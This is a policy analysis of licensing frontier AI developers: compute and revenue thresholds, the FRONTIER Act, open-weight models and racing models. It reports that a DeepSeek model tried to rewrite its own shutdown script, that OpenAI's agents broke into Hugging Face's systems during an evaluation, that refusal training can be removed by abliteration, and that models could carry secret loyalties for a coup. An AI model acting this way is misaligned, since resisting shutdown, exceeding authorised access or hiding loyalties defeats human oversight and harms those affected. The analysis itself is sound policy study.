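Dario Amodei's position is harder to classify. In June he compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, and Axios quoted him as saying that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then named five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole field.

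Under the rules described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or testing organisations they license, would then test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones.

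Whether this amounts to a licence depends on what a developer may do during the tests. If it must wait for the result, the second principle is approval regulation, and it is stricter than the system for medicines because it reaches into training. If the developer may go ahead until the government objects, the principle is a form of supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, points out that the major laboratories already test their models and asks how the tests would be enforced. He also worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. If he is right, the rules would place little burden on the leading companies.

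The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a developer may use a much more capable model to build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* puts the possible period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The effect on competition depends on what the new model is compared with. If it is compared with the best existing model, only the leader has to wait, and the others can gain on it. If it is compared with the developer's own last model, a follower also has to wait, even though its new model may be no better than one a rival already sells.

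The fifth principle, a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry, raises a similar question. In the ranking cited in the previous section, Anthropic's best model had 65 points and Moonshot's had 47. A rule that let each firm improve by at most ten points a year would keep Moonshot at least 18 points behind for as long as Anthropic used its full allowance. If the rule limited only the industry's best model, Moonshot could catch up at its own pace. The per-firm limit would protect Anthropic's lead more effectively than most licences could, even if it applied equally to every developer.

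### Congress after the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections have made a federal law more likely, though probably not soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that AI would be a top priority.

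President Trump can still veto a bill. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and, on the count above, about 31 House Republicans. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen that inaction hurt them and may cooperate.

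Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. It will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Trahan has been rewriting the bill, and her version would add audits and disclosures on recursive self-improvement. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

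The main change in Trahan's new version concerns state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, from June, that would have restricted the states for three years. Trahan's new version would set a federal floor and leave stricter state laws in force. Amodei also now wants federal law to be mainly a floor. This approach would hurt competition, because a developer that has to comply with several states' laws as well as federal law pays some of its fixed costs several times, which burdens the smallest covered developers most. The harm would be limited as long as the states adopted the same thresholds and reporting requirements.

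Other Democrats want much stricter rules than either version. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to ban artificial superintelligence and to pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A pause would stop both leading developers and their challengers, but challengers have less income to sustain them until it ends.

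### How a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold written into law stays the same while developers use more compute each year and better methods let them do more with the same amount. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Suppose also that the law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the developer starts at 4 × 10^24, about what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking.

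| Years after the law passes | Compute the developer uses (FLOP) | Compute needed for what took 10^26 FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The developer reaches the threshold after two years, although it may be no closer to the leaders. A leader that started with 16 times as much compute and grew at the same rate would still have 16 times as much. So a rule meant for the few largest developers gradually comes to cover smaller ones. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the same developer after seven months.

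Meanwhile, the rule begins to miss capable models. After about 14 months, the developer can build a model as capable as those legislators had in mind when they chose 10^26 FLOP, but its training runs stay below the threshold for another ten months. By the third year, even a developer that never used more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP could match that capability without being covered. Cheaper chips make this worse. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, matching a model that cost $200 million to train at the start would cost about $3.4 million three years later.

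Regulators cannot correct both errors by changing the threshold, because one correction requires raising it and the other requires lowering it. If they define a frontier model relative to the most advanced models, they would have to multiply the threshold by five each year to keep covering only developers near the frontier, which would bring it to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after two years. If they define it by danger, they would have to cut the threshold to a third each year to keep covering the same dangerous capability, which would bring it to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years.

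Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years, but only Congress could lower them. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the department to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to take account of gains in efficiency. Those gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the department could not do. The bill therefore protects followers from having the rules extended to them, but it would miss cheaper models that have become dangerous. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

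### What the threshold should measure

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) calls training compute a workable proxy for the frontier but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capability. Developers know their training compute in advance, but thresholds based on it become outdated and can miss capable models. A developer can make a small model much better by training it on a larger model's outputs or by letting it work longer on each question, and training compute doesn't fully reflect either improvement. Epoch's speculative estimate is that even GPT-5 would fall below the American thresholds.

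Revenue is a better measure of whether a firm can afford to comply, but a poor measure of danger, because a developer could give a dangerous model away and earn nothing from it. Revenue can also grow faster than a regulator can react. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in three months in early 2026. The FRONTIER Act adds up three years of revenue, which gives a fast-growing firm more time before it reaches the next tier. Because the bill also counts affiliates, a large company cannot avoid the rules by putting its AI team in a small subsidiary. But a start-up that sold a controlling stake to such a company could move into the top tier immediately.

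Test scores come closest to measuring the danger itself. The US government already uses them in a voluntary scheme under an executive order on AI security. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that security agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered. They then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and makes the final decision. Because the test is classified, developers cannot prepare for it, and newcomers without contacts in the agencies will find it hardest to guess the result.

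A public test would be fairer, but developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. It also could not be used to license training, because the model would not exist yet. And a capability that seems remote when legislators choose it as a criterion may soon be common. The Sanders and Casar bill lists the capacity to get into secured systems without authorisation as one of its criteria for superintelligence, but OpenAI's agents had already got into Hugging Face's systems this way two months before the bill appeared.

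A relative definition, such as the Center for American Progress's, uses no fixed numbers. The Center names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, but it also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot as frontier developers. Because the definition requires a model to match the best models yet includes firms well behind the leaders, a developer in the middle could not tell whether a law using it applied.

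The remaining option is to regulate the firm as a whole, whatever each of its models can do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that rules for models and rules for the uses of AI both face serious objections, and that rules for uses can be at least as onerous as rules for models. A rule for firms might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a company could not avoid the rule by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones, and the rule would cover its internal models as well as the ones it sells. Most start-ups would stay below the threshold for years. But the rule would miss a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, so it works best if dangerous capabilities appear first in big companies.

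Combining these measures reduces some of the errors. California and the FRONTIER Act use compute to decide which models are covered and money to decide how much a developer must do. Because a developer has to meet every condition before the heavier duties apply, a combination protects small firms better than a single test, but it also misses more of the dangerous models. A legislator who would rather cover too many models than too few could apply the duties when any one condition is met, though this would subject more newcomers to them.

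### Whether an exemption protects entrants

An exemption gives a start-up time to grow. A $24 million compliance bill could put a firm with $50 million in the bank out of business, but it is a minor expense for one that spends $1 billion on AI. By the time a developer leaves the exemption, it may also have lawyers, safety staff and customers. Postponing a fixed cost can therefore prevent most of the harm it would do.

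Postponing a review's waiting period until a developer crosses the threshold helps much less. A developer becomes a serious rival to the leaders around the time it crosses the threshold, and by then its spending has grown too. A 30-day review that might have cost it $15 million when it was small and exempt may now cost it $200 million.

Investors will also consider what happens after the exemption ends. In the earlier example, a one-in-five risk of refusal was enough to put off a start-up's investor. Letting the start-up apply three years later would not change that, because it would probably have to sell frontier models before the investment paid off, and it would need the regulator's approval to do so.

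The FRONTIER Act would do little harm of this kind, because it doesn't require developers to pass a review before release. Amodei's second principle could do more harm, depending on how long the tests took and how predictable the results were. Graduated rules, like the FRONTIER Act's three tiers, would help with costs, but a regulator would still have to either approve a model or refuse it. If the law requires approval, a challenger's investors will want to know in advance what the tests are and when the regulator has to decide.

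## What would licensing do to open-weight models?

Several of the firms a few months behind Anthropic and OpenAI, including Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, compete with them by publishing the trained parameters, or weights, of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models. A licence could end this competition without explicitly banning open-weight models, because some ordinary licence conditions require a developer to keep control of its model, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

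### What a developer can no longer do

Suppose a regulator learns, a month after release, that a model helps people design pathogens. If Anthropic sold the model as an online service, it could switch the model off the same day. A developer that had published the weights could take down its download page but not the copies people had already made. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act couldn't remove those copies either.

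Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's oversight of users. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring users, banning them and filtering their requests all depend on controlling access to the model. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse and removes it.

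*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A regulator that tested only the online version, which has the filters, would have badly underestimated how often the model does this without them.

A law might require developers to withdraw a dangerous model on demand, keep its safeguards working, or watch for misuse. Any of these conditions would in practice forbid the open release of frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it might be prudent not to publish models with potentially dangerous capabilities until someone could show how to deploy them safely.

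A licence could avoid the conflict for harmless models by testing what a model can do with its safeguards removed. DeepSeek adopted a similar idea for itself on 3 December 2026. A model approved for its online service now needs separate approval before anyone can download it. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. The first comparison makes sense because a dangerous model adds less risk if people can already download an equally capable one. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the first open model at a new level of capability, so open models would stay behind closed ones for as long as the newest capabilities were dangerous.

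### Openness as a check on power

The fullest argument against such rules is Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which began as a critical review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of them will never do harm. He argues that a regulator that insists on a guarantee will therefore let the public use only a restricted service. People inside the company will keep the full model, which they can study, retrain and use to build better ones, so their advantage over everyone else will grow. Outsiders will try to catch up by stealing the weights or by training their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, so he concludes that the most powerful technology will belong to the rich and the unscrupulous.

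Howard called licensing "a potent centralization force" and thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and to require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. If benchtop DNA printers could produce a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he considered a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers.

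Howard wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which weakens this part of his argument. He also thought control was futile because weights are so easy to copy. But if the weights leaked to everyone, a licence would concentrate very little power. His worry about power holds only if they leak to criminals and governments while the law-abiding public has no access to them.

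In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, and warned that restrictions on open research would leave a small number of companies in control of AI. The same month, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source developers.

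Both men signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that year, along with more than 1,800 other people. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that people can abuse proprietary ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also wanted lower barriers for new developers, and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. They acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should release open models, so the statement isn't a case against every licence. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology later wrote a letter urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of models.

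Some of the signatories worked for companies that benefited from open models, such as Meta and Mistral. That doesn't make them wrong, but a company can stop releasing model weights when its interests change. Meta released its Llama models openly, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker identified a more basic limit, which Narechania and Sitaraman also saw: free models leave their users dependent on the few companies that supply chips and cloud computing. Anyone who wants to train a successor depends on those companies even more. Zhipu's experience supports this view, because publishing its models did not protect it from the American limits on rented chips that reportedly delayed its releases. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek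 is trying to escape the problem by moving to Huawei's chips and adapting its software to them.

Open weights still give users some bargaining power. A hospital that has downloaded a model can move it from Amazon's computers to Microsoft's or to its own, whereas a customer of a closed model depends on both the developer and the cloud company.

### How dangerous open models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used a known trick to get around its training. But it never refused in ten tasks where the testers had it build working attacks on browser software and didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions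 more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The testers had left its refusal training in place, so the results understate what a determined user could get from it. AISI overcame the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again.

A newer result is more worrying because it concerns software that people use every day. When programmers repair a flaw in a browser, attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, then exploit it until users install the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned such repairs to Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, which a small criminal group could afford.

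Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

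Closed models have weak safeguards too. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around one in Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Anthropic, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, Anthropic could still disable the model, and it did so under government orders.

None of these tests measures actual attacks. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about dangers other than cyberattacks. The evidence is strong enough to justify testing a very capable model before its release. It supports a delay better than a permanent ban, because AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models.

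### How far behind they are, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other estimates vary with the date and the skill tested.

| Evaluator and date | Skill tested | Lag of the best open models |
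|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. However, private tests are often run on open models hosted by outside companies, and a poorly hosted model may score lower than it should. The newsletter Interconnects adds that Epoch and CAISI test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that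 developers train them to use.

The leading open developers are Chinese. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released the previous August, scored 141. Zhipu's GLM models have since led the cyber tests.

American companies use these models heavily. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese models took the top four places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, over 30 days in autumn 2026. OpenRouter's customers are already comparing prices,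 so the ranking probably exaggerates the Chinese share of the whole market.

Price explains much of the demand for open-weight models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Even two congressional chairmen investigating the use of Chinese models acknowledged, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that companies may choose Chinese open models for their competitive capabilities, lower cost and greater customisation.

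This popularity has brought the developers little money. CAISI puts Zhipu's revenue for 2025 at $105 million. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, so the hosting fees presumably go to those providers rather than to Alibaba.

### If only American developers need a licence

Premise 4 of the objection is that licensing moves power to US firms. For open models, a licence that bound only American developers would do the opposite. OpenAI, Google and Meta could no longer publish the weights of models near the frontier, while Chinese firms such as Zhipu and Moonshot still could. An Indonesian bank that wanted to run a strong model on its own computers would then have to choose a Chinese one.

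Licensing would not immediately conflict with open-weight releases under a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's models are both below it by about the same amount. The conflict would begin if the law defined frontier models by capability, or once open developers started using much more compute.

The United States is already weak in open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the same two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, concluded in November 2026 that the country has no open models that match Chinese ones on price and performance. They fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make other countries dependent on China. A licence that discouraged American open releases would help Beijing do this.

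The dependence would be limited, though. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch off a model that the Indonesian bank has already downloaded. Chinese developers would mainly gain influence over which models engineers adopt next, because those who have built their products on Kimi will tend to wait for its next version and would be in trouble if Moonshot stopped publishing new ones.

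Beijing might also restrict open releases. President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in a speech in July 2026, and many observers took this as a promise. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi next recommended ensuring that AI stays secure and controllable, and that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, still argues that broad access makes AI more secure. DeepSeek's new policy is more cautious, but the company wrote it and can change it.

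### One rule for every model on the US market

The US government could instead apply the same rule to every frontier model used in the United States, foreign or domestic. Hassabis's plan would eventually do this for both open and closed models. TechCentral objects that he doesn't explain how an American body would make DeepSeek or Zhipu submit their models for testing.

A regulator could test a foreign open-weight model without the developer's help, though only after the weights were published. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and dated its assessment 22 days after the release. The law could forbid American cloud companies to host such a model, and American businesses to use it, until it passed the test. Most large users would probably obey, since they have lawyers and a lot to lose.

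Smaller users would be harder to control, because a start-up can run a downloaded model on its own machines without telling anyone. Modified models would also be a problem, because a regulator would have to decide how much retraining turns an unapproved model into a new one. Composer 2, for example, is an American product built on a Chinese model.

Washington has so far considered narrower measures. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes discussions about security warnings, limits on government purchases, and adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List. That list mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, but Americans can still download its models. Officials had also considered listing open-weight developers for training on the outputs of American models, but according to *Washington Is Not Banning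 Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), they had not done so by mid-October. That month, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. In November, Reuters reported a plan to make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The White House's voluntary testing scheme reportedly leaves out open models.

A rule covering all models would remove the advantage Chinese developers would otherwise have in the United States. It would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from open models, their cheapest competitors, while those models waited for approval, and permanently if the regulator required safeguards that no open model can keep. Premise 4 would then be true of the American market.

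The rule would still favour Chinese developers abroad. An American company can't easily publish a model for foreigners only, because anyone in the United States could get hold of a copy, so if the US government refused it a licence, it would lose every market. Zhipu would lose its American business customers but could keep supplying everyone else. American open developers would compete on equal terms abroad only if China or the customers' own countries adopted a similar rule.

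## Would fewer frontier developers be safer?

Some people who worry about AI accidents consider having fewer developers a benefit of licensing, whereas the centralisation objection is based on the assumption that it is a drawback. One of their reasons, which Altman gave to the Senate, is that a regulator would have fewer firms to watch. Vipra and Korinek report that AI safety researchers have said the same. A regulator with 60 qualified testers could send 20 to each of three developers, but only six to each of ten.

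Competition can also push developers to take risks. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. A few companies could agree to slow down more easily than many could, although in the United States they might need an antitrust waiver first.

### Counting the risks

Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* developers all avoid one is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This is 2.97% with three developers and 9.56% with ten.

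This calculation assumes that each developer's risk stays at 1% regardless of how many competitors it has or how closely a regulator watches it. Ten developers with a 0.3% risk each would be about as safe as three with a 1% risk each, so a licence that made all ten more careful could reduce the total risk as much as one that shut out seven. The calculation also assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If every developer used the same training method and the danger came from a flaw in that method, they might all fail together or not at all, in which case the total risk would be 1% whether there were three developers or ten.

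The average risk matters less if one reckless developer can cause a disaster for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious participant determines the outcome. If each developer has a one-in-ten chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. Licensing would keep out reckless developers if it tested for safety, but if it excluded firms through cost and delay, it would keep out poorer ones, who may be just as careful as the rest.

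An American licence would also leave most foreign developers in place. If it removed one of ten developers worldwide, the risk in the first example would fall only from 9.56% to 8.65%.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how rivalry changes the risk. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is high, capability matters much more than willingness to take risks.

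A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team reduces its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1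 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

Because the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two with an enmity of 1. The table applies the formulas to several cases.

| What the teams know | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
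|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Only their own | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Only their own | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Five teams are safer than two in the last row because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is low. The most capable team wins, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once *µ* exceeds about 3.8.

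Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, but also building trust and sharing discoveries. A licence that shuts out some developers does not reduce the enmity between the others.

The model also leaves out much of the real market. In the model, one team wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but several companies now sell frontier models at once. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not won any final race. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, while a real developer may gain customers by being safer.

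### Slowing the race without removing developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a newer model to compare reducing the number of developers with regulating them. In the model, each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A faster developer is more likely to win the market, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. Each developer bears only part of the danger it creates, so they all advance too fast.

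In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These are not forecasts, since Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The comparisons between policies are more useful:

| Policy, starting from three racing developers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
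| No change | 75% |
| One developer slows down drastically on its own | 57% |
| All three spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| One developer disappears | 53% |
| All three follow a common limit on capability research | 6% |

Raising every developer's safety spending therefore helps about as much as removing a competitor, even though the developers respond by racing faster. The common limit helps far more, but it cuts capability research to almost nothing and stretches the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common limit lowers it to about 4%.

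The finding that developers race harder when there are more of them depends on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same as developers join. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, newcomers don't necessarily make the others race harder, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five developers.

Openness could also slow the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common limit. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private. The danger in the model is loss of control, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals and misuse of the published work.

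Developers might slow down without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. Both firms race if the danger is low, but perpetual racing is not an equilibrium if the danger is high, because each firm has too much to lose. Between these levels, either outcome is possible.

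Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually increased the danger, but in their model each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close has reason to take more risk and no later chance to respond. Real developers can respond to each other, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's result more relevant to inspections and disclosure rules. Two firms can probably watch each other more easily than ten can, but a two-firm model can't measure the difference.

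*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's previous choice. Company executives may behave differently from people playing a game, but if they don't, a licence that delayed challengers without removing them could make the challengers less careful.

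### How a few people could seize power

The main case against having few developers is that they, or the government that controls them, might abuse their power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power in a country today needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a very small group might succeed without them, even in an established democracy.

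Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models. Military robots running those models, for example, could pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most advanced AI to themselves and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking until nobody could stop them.

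An executive can't easily gain a decisive advantage from a private model if three rivals have models nearly as good. Rivals also employ people who know how to check whether a model is secretly loyal to someone and have a reason to expose it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But competition between companies offers less protection against a head of state, who could buy obedient systems from any of them.

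Having more developers also puts more executives in a position to attempt a coup. If each of ten companies had a 1% chance of being led by someone who would attempt one, the same arithmetic as for accidents would give a 9.56% chance of at least one such leader. The argument for competition is that each attempt would be much less likely to succeed, because a coup, unlike an accident, requires everyone else to be too weak to stop it.

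The danger of an AI-enabled coup is hard to weigh because none has happened yet, and the scenarios depend on AI that can replace most of an army or a government. Catastrophic loss of control hasn't happened either, so both sides rely mainly on reasoning about future systems.

### One Western project or several

Some people want to go much further than licensing and combine all Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson concluded that centralisation was "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stressed that they were very uncertain.

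A single project would end racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think that regulation could also reduce this racing, and that companies sometimes compete to be safer, for instance by publishing safety research or examining each other's systems. A race between separate companies might therefore be less dangerous than it looks.

The effect of a single Western project on competition with China is unclear. The West might gain a bigger lead by pooling its computers, and could then pause at the most dangerous point without falling behind. But China might combine its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the Western project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

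Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target, so China might try harder and earlier to steal its models. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing models, because they are less able to break through strong defences.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor to expose its abuses, and less commercial reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the two would be less able to check each other. Rules could require the project to share its models or forbid it to lobby, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once it had become powerful.

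They list several things that could change their minds, including evidence that multiple projects can't be kept secure or that regulation can't slow a race between companies. Their view also depends on how likely they think a catastrophe from misaligned AI is, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They put the chance below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought it was 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

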